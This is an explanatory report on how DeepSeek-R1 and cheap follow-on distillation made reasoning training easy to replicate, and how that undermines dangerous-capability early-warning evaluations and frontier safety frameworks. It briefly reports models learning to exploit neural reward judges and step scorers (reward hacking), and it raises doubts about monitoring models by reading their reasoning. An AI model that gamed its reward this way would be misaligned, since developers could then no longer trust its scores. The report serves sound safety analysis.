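# Cheap Replication of Reasoning Training after DeepSeek-R1, and What It Does to Early Warning

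## Reasoning models and early warning before January 2025

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and kept its method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability, along with its parameters and an account of its training. Within weeks, small groups were producing similar gains on mathematics and code for tens to thousands of dollars. That speed raised a problem for AI safety, because companies and governments had planned to learn of dangerous abilities in advance by testing the most advanced models, which only a few companies could afford to build. If a cheap extra round of training can greatly improve a model, such abilities may also appear in models from developers that publish no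 tests.

### How developers train a language model

A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. The result is a base model. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, attribute a model's grammar, factual knowledge and elementary reasoning to this stage, which they call pre-training.

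Post-training is all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem without being given an answer to imitate. A program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers write the model's behaviour as a policy, π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is usually the next token, but it can also be a step of the argument or a whole solution. The score, or reward, may come only at the end. On a mathematics problem, a few lines of code can compare the final answer with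 the known one. A short story has no known answer, so developers train a separate reward model to predict which stories people prefer.

Because the training data come from the model's own attempts, nobody has to write out solutions, and the model can go beyond what human teachers could demonstrate. But reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some problems. A model picks each token from a vocabulary of thousands, so an untrained network would almost never produce a correct solution to learn from. Zeng and colleagues consider reinforcement learning from scratch exceptionally hard for this reason. A group that does reinforcement learning cheaply is therefore building on a base model that someone else has already paid to train.

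A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes out for one problem. Traces are good training material for other models. In a technique called distillation, a developer fine-tunes a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Zeng and colleagues considered distillation a limited way to imitate o1 because the teacher's ability sets a ceiling on the student's. Open-weight models further increase the number of people who can train reasoning models, since anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and train it further. The original developer cannot monitor or stop this.

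Much of the evidence about reasoning models comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Each year it has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it. With only 30 problems a year, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a gap of that size between two models may mean little unless the testers average over many attempts. The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right.

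### What OpenAI showed with o1, and what it withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, the company's earlier general-purpose model, solved an average of 1.8 of the 15 problems on the 2024 AIME, or 12%. (An appendix to the announcement gives its single-attempt score as 9.3%.) With one attempt at each problem, o1 averaged 11.1, or 74%. Its score rose to 83% when it tried each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts, enough for a place among the top 500 students in the country.

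o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors in simulated programming contests, while GPT-4o ranked in the 11th. It also outscored experts with doctorates, recruited by OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its gains over GPT-4o on that test varied by subject. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology, the subject most relevant to the risk of biological weapons. A large gain in contest mathematics is therefore weak evidence of an equal gain in a dangerous skill.

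OpenAI also plotted AIME accuracy against computing power on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and also as the model used more to think about each problem. Both methods could raise scores without a larger base model, and OpenAI said the limits on scaling them differ substantially from those on pre-training.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, the company explains in general terms that training led o1 to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. Users saw a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw traces. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the traces, including the wish to keep them unaltered so that it could monitor them for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage, since a rival would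 want the raw traces for distillation.

Outside researchers had to guess how o1 worked, and they disagreed. Zeng and colleagues, at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave search a central role in their reconstruction. Search would produce better solutions both during training and when answering, much as it does in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that explores a tree of possible moves. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a simpler reading, in which o1 runs no explicit search algorithm and reinforcement learning just makes the model better at exploring alternatives within one chain of text. The disagreement mattered in practice because a system that searches over steps needs a way to score each step, which can take a lot of expert labelling, whereas the simpler design needs a good base model, problems with known answers and computing time.

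An early attempt to copy o1 shows how uncertain replication was. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) documents the group's work from the day o1 was announced until 8 October. They said they were not trying to match o1, which they considered extremely challenging with the information and resources available. They experimented with a reward model for individual steps and with trees of reasoning paths. The result they valued most came from fine-tuning a model on 327 examples that included false starts and corrections. It scored about 8 points higher than a model fine-tuned on direct solutions on MATH500, a 500-problem test considerably easier than AIME. The gain from so few examples was suggestive, but the group was still far from matching o1.

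Competitors with more resources moved faster. *Exploring OpenAI O1 Model Replication* (Hu, 2024) recorded that by late November 2024, three Chinese reasoning models (Kimi K0-Math, DeepSeek R1 Lite and Qwen QwQ) had drawn attention to replication. By that measure, OpenAI's lead had lasted less than three months. Outsiders still could not tell how much data, computing power or skill a comparable model required.

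### Testing for danger in advance

In this field, early warning means learning that a dangerous ability exists or is near while there is still time to prepare. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the idea its standard form in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), more than a year before o1. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. General-purpose training can produce skills nobody intended, so a developer has to look for them.

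The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do something harmful if someone misused it or it acted against its developer's intentions. Such capabilities include finding and exploiting software flaws, giving workable instructions for a biological weapon, and breaking out of the model's local environment to run copies of itself elsewhere. Separate alignment evaluations would measure whether the model tends to use these capabilities harmfully.

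The warning comes from testing models weaker than the one the developer is worried about. Before a large training run, the developer tests previous models and smaller experimental ones to try to forecast what the run will produce. It repeats the tests at regular intervals during the run. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests of widely varying difficulty, so that scores would rise noticeably as models approached a danger threshold. They also wanted testers to use prompting or fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities, a practice known as elicitation. After a worrying result, the developer could delay the run, change the training methods or train a smaller model instead, and alert other developers and regulators.

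On 17 May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's timetable for "early warning evaluations". The *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the developer adds protections. One such level is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google planned to run the evaluations each time a model's effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, the amount of data, algorithmic improvements and raw computing power.

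The tests were to have a safety buffer as wide as the interval between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous ability arrives at 60 units of effective compute. The early warning test must then be designed so that the model passes it by 10 units. A developer whose model did not pass at 9 units has to test again by 54, when the model will pass but still be short of 60. If protections were not ready by then, Google would pause development or deployment, or add further measures such as more precise tests. Google aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025.

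Post-training fitted awkwardly into such timetables because developers could quantify growth in pre-training but could track growth in post-training only by time elapsed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a later version of the equivalent policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's triggers for a full assessment include a fourfold rise in effective compute and six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic says it measures the fine-tuning in calendar time because it has no metric that would estimate the effect more precisely.

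Governments took up the same approach at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where Britain and South Korea secured voluntary promises from 16 companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company agrees to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protections, to monitor how close its models come to them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A company that cannot keep the risks below its thresholds agrees not to develop or deploy the model at all. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to the 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe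 AI risks* reports.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* described the 16 signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese developer among them. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi) did not sign, and all three had reasoning models by the end of the year. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. On a literal reading, a company could sign and have no obligations for a model a few months behind the leaders.

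### The assumptions, and a warning from 2023

These plans could work if dangerous abilities emerged only from very large training runs, few developers could pay for such runs, and those few tested their models thoroughly. A handful of companies would then encounter each dangerous ability first, and everyone else would have time to prepare before other developers caught up.

There were good reasons to believe this in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues expected extreme risks to be concentrated at the frontier in the near term, and they observed that leading developers advanced the frontier mainly through greater scale and more efficient designs. By one estimate, the computing power for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost around $50 million. They also acknowledged weaknesses in this view. An ability may emerge only above a certain scale, so smaller models would show no sign of it. Researchers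 may also overlook an ability that a model already has, known as capability overhang. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its results.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put numbers on this kind of late improvement in December 2023. They surveyed techniques that raise a model's performance after pre-training, including better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning on carefully chosen data. To compare them, they defined a compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, apply the technique, and record the new performance. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. The gain is

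C′ / C

so a gain of 5 means that the technique did as much for that test as a training run five times larger. Most of the techniques they surveyed scored above 5 and some above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

Two of their cases resemble what small groups would do with reasoning in 2025. The first is distillation. Mukherjee and colleagues had fine-tuned Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% of the compute used to train the original model, and Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain was between 4 and 24 and used the midpoint, about 10.

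In the other case, the model produced its own training data. Haluptzok and colleagues had a model write programming puzzles and solutions to them, ran the solutions in a Python interpreter, and fine-tuned the model on those that worked. This took about 0.04% of the original training compute. It improved the smallest model in the family more than switching to the largest would have, which puts the gain above 22. The automatic check accounted for much of the benefit. In a separate experiment, the score of a small model trained on a larger model's solutions rose from 7.5% to 21.5% without the interpreter's check and to 38.2% with it.

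Davidson and colleagues placed little confidence in any single estimate. They ran no experiments, and their Orca comparison uses models that differ in design and training data. The puzzle result counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds, and the comparison model had not been fine-tuned for code. The ratio also becomes enormous wherever larger training runs barely help, and a fitted estimate for one mathematics benchmark was 1,200,000. Most of the techniques also improve a narrow set of skills, whereas more pre-training tends to improve everything. The evidence supports the claim that cheap gains of several-fold were common on particular tests, but it does not show that any model became ten or twenty times better overall.

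Even so, a single technique with a gain of 10 would exhaust a sixfold safety buffer if the gain carried over to the dangerous skill. Google's framework made some allowance for this. It counted abilities that reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning would add, and it set a three-month testing interval for fine-tuning progress. That interval works when the developer who runs the tests also does the fine-tuning, but it gives no protection when someone else fine-tunes a copy.

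Davidson and colleagues drew similar conclusions. They advised developers to test models with the best available enhancements, treat the results as a lower bound and act well before the danger point. They suggested that developers might manage with smaller buffers if they monitored how customers used a model and blocked risky enhancements. Developers lose that option once the model's weights are public. Rules that identify dangerous projects by the large number of AI chips they use would also miss enhancements that need very few.

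The Orca case can also be read more reassuringly. Distillation needs a better model as the teacher, so it cannot by itself take anyone past the frontier. Followers catch up sooner, but the leading companies still encounter each new ability first and can report it. The puzzle experiment is less reassuring, because an interpreter checked the answers and the method needed no stronger model. DeepSeek's account of R1 later described the same principle, automatic checking of the model's own attempts, at a far larger scale.

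## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and what was released

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models built on the same base model. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate at that stage. R1, the better-known model, had further rounds of training that made its output easier to read and made it more useful as a general assistant. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both. Its first version left out the cost and several important settings, which DeepSeek supplied for the peer-reviewed article that *Nature* published in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

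### The base model, the prompt and the rewards

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model from December 2024. The base model is a mixture of experts, meaning that only some of its parameters (37 billion of 671 billion) are active for any one token, which saves a great deal of computation. DeepSeek had pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a large amount of mathematics and code.

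Developers commonly fine-tune a base model on human-written solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that such solutions would narrow what the model tried. Written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

The model's only guidance was a short prompt, which contained no advice on how to reason. The prompt described a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first reasons and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer each in their own pair of tags. DeepSeek inserted a training question at the end and let the model continue the text.

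DeepSeek needed training questions that a computer could mark. It lists about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

A program then gave every response two equally weighted scores, one for accuracy and one for format. For a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program ran the model's solution against a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. Neither score measured the quality of the reasoning. Researchers use the term "verifiable reward" for a score that a fixed rule can compute. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge responses to these problems because its models had learned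 to exploit such a judge's flaws in long training runs. This failure is known as reward hacking.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

DeepSeek had introduced its training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The established method, PPO, usually trains a second network, the value model, to predict from a half-written answer how well the finished answer will score. The value model is often about as large as the model in training, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation. The prediction is also very hard to make when a long answer may reverse itself halfway through. GRPO removes the value model. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer is judged against the average score of the group.

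For R1-Zero the group size, G, was 16. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage, Aᵢ, which measures how much better or worse that answer was than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right and only the accuracy reward counts. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero. Training makes the four right answers more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable. If all 16 answers have the required format, the format reward raises every score equally and doesn't change the advantages.

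A correct answer gets more weight when fewer of the other answers are correct. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, while each of the others gets −0.26.

When all 16 answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for every answer. The same happens when all 16 are wrong. The standard deviation is also zero, and in practice the advantages count as zero. The group contains no contrast between good and bad attempts, so the question teaches the model nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the G answers are right, the update a question produces is the difference between the average direction that favours the right answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones, multiplied by

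√(k(G − k)) / G

This multiplier is the group's standard deviation. It is 0.5 when the answers split evenly, 0.433 in the example above, and zero when they all agree.

If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a whole group agrees is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With 16 attempts at a question that the model solves 5% of the time, 44% of groups contain no right answer and are wasted. At a 1% success rate the figure is 85%. Bay and Yearick also applied the formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would teach nothing. (Some later variants of GRPO discard these groups.)

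This calculation shows why the method needs a capable base model. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* article, makes the same point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. DeepSeek's early experiments fit this account. Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gain on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Size is not the only factor, however. DeepSeek later trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. A small model may be enough if its pre-training lets it find some right answers.

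The advantages enter a larger formula, the objective, which training tries to increase:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ) ]

where

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ|q) / π_old(oᵢ|q)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ|q) / π_θ(oᵢ|q) − log( π_ref(oᵢ|q) / π_θ(oᵢ|q) ) − 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, q for a question and oᵢ for the i-th answer to it. E means the average over questions and sampled answers, and Σᵢ adds up the G answers in a group.
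- π_θ(oᵢ|q) is the probability that the model, as it now stands, would write answer oᵢ. π_old is the slightly older copy of the model that actually wrote it. Their ratio, ρᵢ, starts at 1 and rises as training makes the answer more likely.
- "clip" holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and "min" takes the smaller of the two products. Together they remove any benefit from pushing the probability of a good answer beyond the upper limit, or that of a bad answer below the lower one.
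- Dᵢ estimates how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy, π_ref. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of this penalty.

The older copy appears because generating answers is slow, so DeepSeek did it in bulk. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, 16 to each of 512 questions. DeepSeek split them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the parameters once per batch, so by the last batch the model differed slightly from the one that had written the answers. The limits on change were loose. β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates. For R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which allows the probability of a good answer to grow elevenfold before the limit applies. DeepSeek found that a lower value blocked learning from too many tokens and a higher one could make training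 unstable.

GRPO's main advantage is that it spares a group with limited resources the careful tuning and the second network that PPO needs. In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 updates and used about 5.3 million answers. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% when it answered each problem 16 times and submitted the most common answer. Both scores were slightly above those OpenAI had announced for o1.

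The starting figure of 15.6% makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it comes from a raw base model that had not been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, which shares that base, scored 39.2%. The rise from about 39% to 78% is a fairer measure of what reasoning training added, and it is still very large. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each problem, which limits the role of chance.

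Memorised answers are a more serious concern. The base model's training data run to July 2024, after the 2024 exam took place, so they may include its problems. DeepSeek removed texts that shared about ten consecutive words with test questions, but acknowledged that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. The 2025 exam is a better check because it came after R1's training. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, or 75%, compared with 80% for o1 and 22% for V3, so most of its improvement over V3 holds on new problems.

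R1-Zero's answers also grew longer throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Longer reasoning evidently led to right answers more often, so training reinforced it. DeepSeek initially capped answers at 32,768 tokens. When it raised the cap to 65,536 after update 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped. One likely reason is that attempts the old cap would have cut off could now reach an answer. The jump also complicates forecasts based on earlier training results, because it came from changing one setting on an existing model.

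The content of the reasoning also changed. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning to reflect on its work. Kambhampati told Science News that he doubts the text reveals how the model reaches its answers. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a successful answer, including those that did not help, so the training does not single out the useful steps. Whether he is right does not affect the higher scores, but it matters to anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

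### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one answer, wrote reasoning that was hard to read, and followed instructions badly. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages, and called the models at the end of the first three Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

DeepSeek first collected several thousand examples of readable reasoning. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a legible format, and had human annotators and its V3 model rewrite them in a conversational first-person style. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples. DeepSeek cautions that the vivid, human-sounding reasoning in R1 mainly reflects this engineering and does not indicate human-like intelligence. The second stage was reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with a reward added for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance but made the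 text easier to read.

In the third stage, DeepSeek produced training data that it would also use for its small models. It had the second-stage model answer a large set of questions several times each and kept only the correct, readable answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. This yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, then fine-tuned the original base model, V3-Base, on all 800,000. The resulting model, Dev3, therefore acquired its reasoning ability entirely from written examples, yet it scored 78.1% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero. The research group Epoch AI concluded that a limited amount of fine-tuning on reasoning traces can turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

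The last stage was 1,700 updates of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning problems. For open-ended requests, it trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. It used these reward models only in the final 400 updates, because in a longer training run the helpfulness score kept rising while the language model's results in programming contests fell.

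The table shows single-attempt accuracy on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, the science test on which o1 had outscored experts. IFEval measures how often a model obeys explicit instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports the percentage of comparisons in which a judging model prefers the tested model's answers.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
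| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Most of R1's additional training went into making it a better assistant, and its AIME score was only two points higher than R1-Zero's. On GPQA Diamond, the less polished R1-Zero scored more than four points higher than R1. Someone who tested only R1 would have slightly underestimated the scientific ability that the base model could support.

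Gains were also much smaller where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, R1 scored 49.2% and the ordinary V3 scored 42.0%. Checking an attempted repair takes a long time, which slows training, and DeepSeek had not yet used reinforcement learning widely on such tasks. It expects the method to work on any task that a program can reliably check. By that standard, it is more likely to work on some hacking tasks than on laboratory biology, where a check may require a physical experiment.

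DeepSeek also reported two failed approaches, both relevant to the earlier dispute over how o1 worked. The first was a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning. Steps are hard to define and judge, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. The second was tree search in the style of AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a value model good enough to guide the search. DeepSeek does not conclude that either approach is hopeless, and its results do not show what OpenAI did. But they do show that a developer can match o1's scores on mathematics without step-by-step scoring or search, two of the most demanding techniques an imitator might have needed.

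### Smaller models trained on R1's data

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The six models had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. This is distillation, with DeepSeek's large model as the teacher. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to any of the six afterwards.

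DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well by learning from its own attempts. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 updates with essentially the R1-Zero recipe. The table compares the resulting model with the distilled model of the same size and with several others. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming-contest problems, and all figures are pass@1 percentages.

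| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test than the one trained directly with reinforcement learning, by 25.6 points on AIME and 7.1 on GPQA Diamond. Distillation was probably also much cheaper, because the directly trained model had to write roughly 5 million answers, while the distilled model only trained on 800,000 finished ones, two or three times over. DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones.

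This is one comparison on one base model, and it leaves out the cost of training the distilled model's teacher. It is good evidence about the position of a follower who can download R1, but weaker evidence about a developer at the frontier. DeepSeek itself expects that advancing further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Even without a teacher, the direct method brought a 32-billion-parameter model to about the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model, which scored 50.0% on AIME.

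The table also shows that the ability transferred unevenly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on contest mathematics but far lower on science and code. Of the 800,000 examples, about 395,000 were on mathematics and 211,000 on code, but only about 10,000 were on the sciences. The smallest model can also store little factual knowledge, and reasoning traces do not easily make up for that.

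### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. It multiplied the number of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip, in this case Nvidia's H800) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

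The hours match DeepSeek's description of the runs, which used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1.

Before DeepSeek disclosed these numbers, Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million. It had to guess how many answers the model wrote per update and assumed 65,536, but the true number was 512. The actual cost was only three or four times lower than the estimate, so generating long answers must have used the chips much less efficiently than Epoch AI assumed. Outsiders could therefore infer little about the scale of a reasoning run from the first version of the paper, even though it was unusually open.

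The largest cost missing from the $294,000 is pre-training the base model, V3. Epoch AI calculates that this took 2.66 million GPU-hours, worth about $5.3 million at the same rental price, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives roughly $6 million. By Epoch AI's figure, training R1 took about 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training V3. The $294,000 also excludes trial runs on smaller models, the failed attempts at step scoring and tree search, the distilled models, salaries and overheads. It is based on the price of renting chips, which is quite different from the cost of buying and housing 512 of them.

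The $294,000 figure greatly understates what DeepSeek spent to produce R1, but it may be closer to what a competent group would need to spend to do the same later. That group could download V3, which DeepSeek had already published, instead of paying for pre-training, and could read which experiments had failed instead of repeating them.

### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. R1 carries the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also released code and instructions for using the models, and a detailed account of the method. Its example setup for the full R1 uses 16 H800 chips, which most individuals can't afford, but the smaller distilled models need far less hardware. R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September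 2025, according to Scientific American.

DeepSeek did not release its training code. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the 800,000 fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement-learning questions in some detail but provides only samples of them. One version of the paper contains a promise to publish the full sets, with "xxx" where the web address should be. DeepSeek has not published the base model's pre-training data either. Outsiders therefore could not rule out that some reasoning examples had come from OpenAI's models, which people at OpenAI suspected and DeepSeek denied.

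The gaps make an exact reproduction impossible. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but DeepSeek's list of reasoning questions adds up to only about 80,000. R1-Zero may have trained on a different set, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check without the data.

Someone who wanted the reasoning ability but did not need to repeat the experiment could do without the missing pieces. Public collections of mathematics problems with known answers already existed, and the GRPO formula had been published. R1 also shows its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's from users. Anyone with access to R1 could ask it a few thousand questions and keep the responses as training data.

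## Copying reasoning by training on a stronger model's answers, 2025

The simplest way to copy a reasoning model is distillation, which needs only the model's written solutions. Small groups began doing this in January 2025, one of them shortly before R1 came out. By June, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had scored 69% on AIME 2024, five points below the score OpenAI had announced for o1 nine months earlier.

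### The procedure

A group gathers problems with known answers, mostly from public collections of competition mathematics and programming exercises, and usually drops the ones an ordinary model can already solve. It sends the rest to a teacher model and saves the full reasoning traces and answers. It then checks the answers with a program, as DeepSeek did, discards the traces whose answers fail, and fine-tunes the student model on the others.

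Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of the copies, write it as

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(c|q) ]

Here q is a question and c is the teacher's whole response to it, reasoning included. π_θ(c|q) is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, would write exactly that response, and E is the average over the training examples. Because the student writes one token at a time, the logarithm splits into a sum over the tokens:

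log π_θ(c|q) = Σₜ log π_θ(cₜ | q, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

A token that the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a token it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. If the teacher writes "Wait" and rechecks a step where the student would have gone straight to an answer, that token has a large effect on the update, and the student becomes more likely to stop and check in similar places.

Pre-training uses the same calculation on different text.

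### Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Sky-T1* in early January 2025, before R1. The team used Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary Alibaba chat model, as the student. The 17,000 examples were mostly mathematics, with about 5,000 on code. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 chips, or 152 GPU-hours, and cost about $450. This is roughly $3 per GPU-hour, a useful rate for estimating the cost of the later projects.

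The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, slightly above the 40.0% that NovaSky lists for o1-preview, an early version of o1. Its score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, rose from 45.5% to 56.8%, still far below o1-preview's 75.2%.

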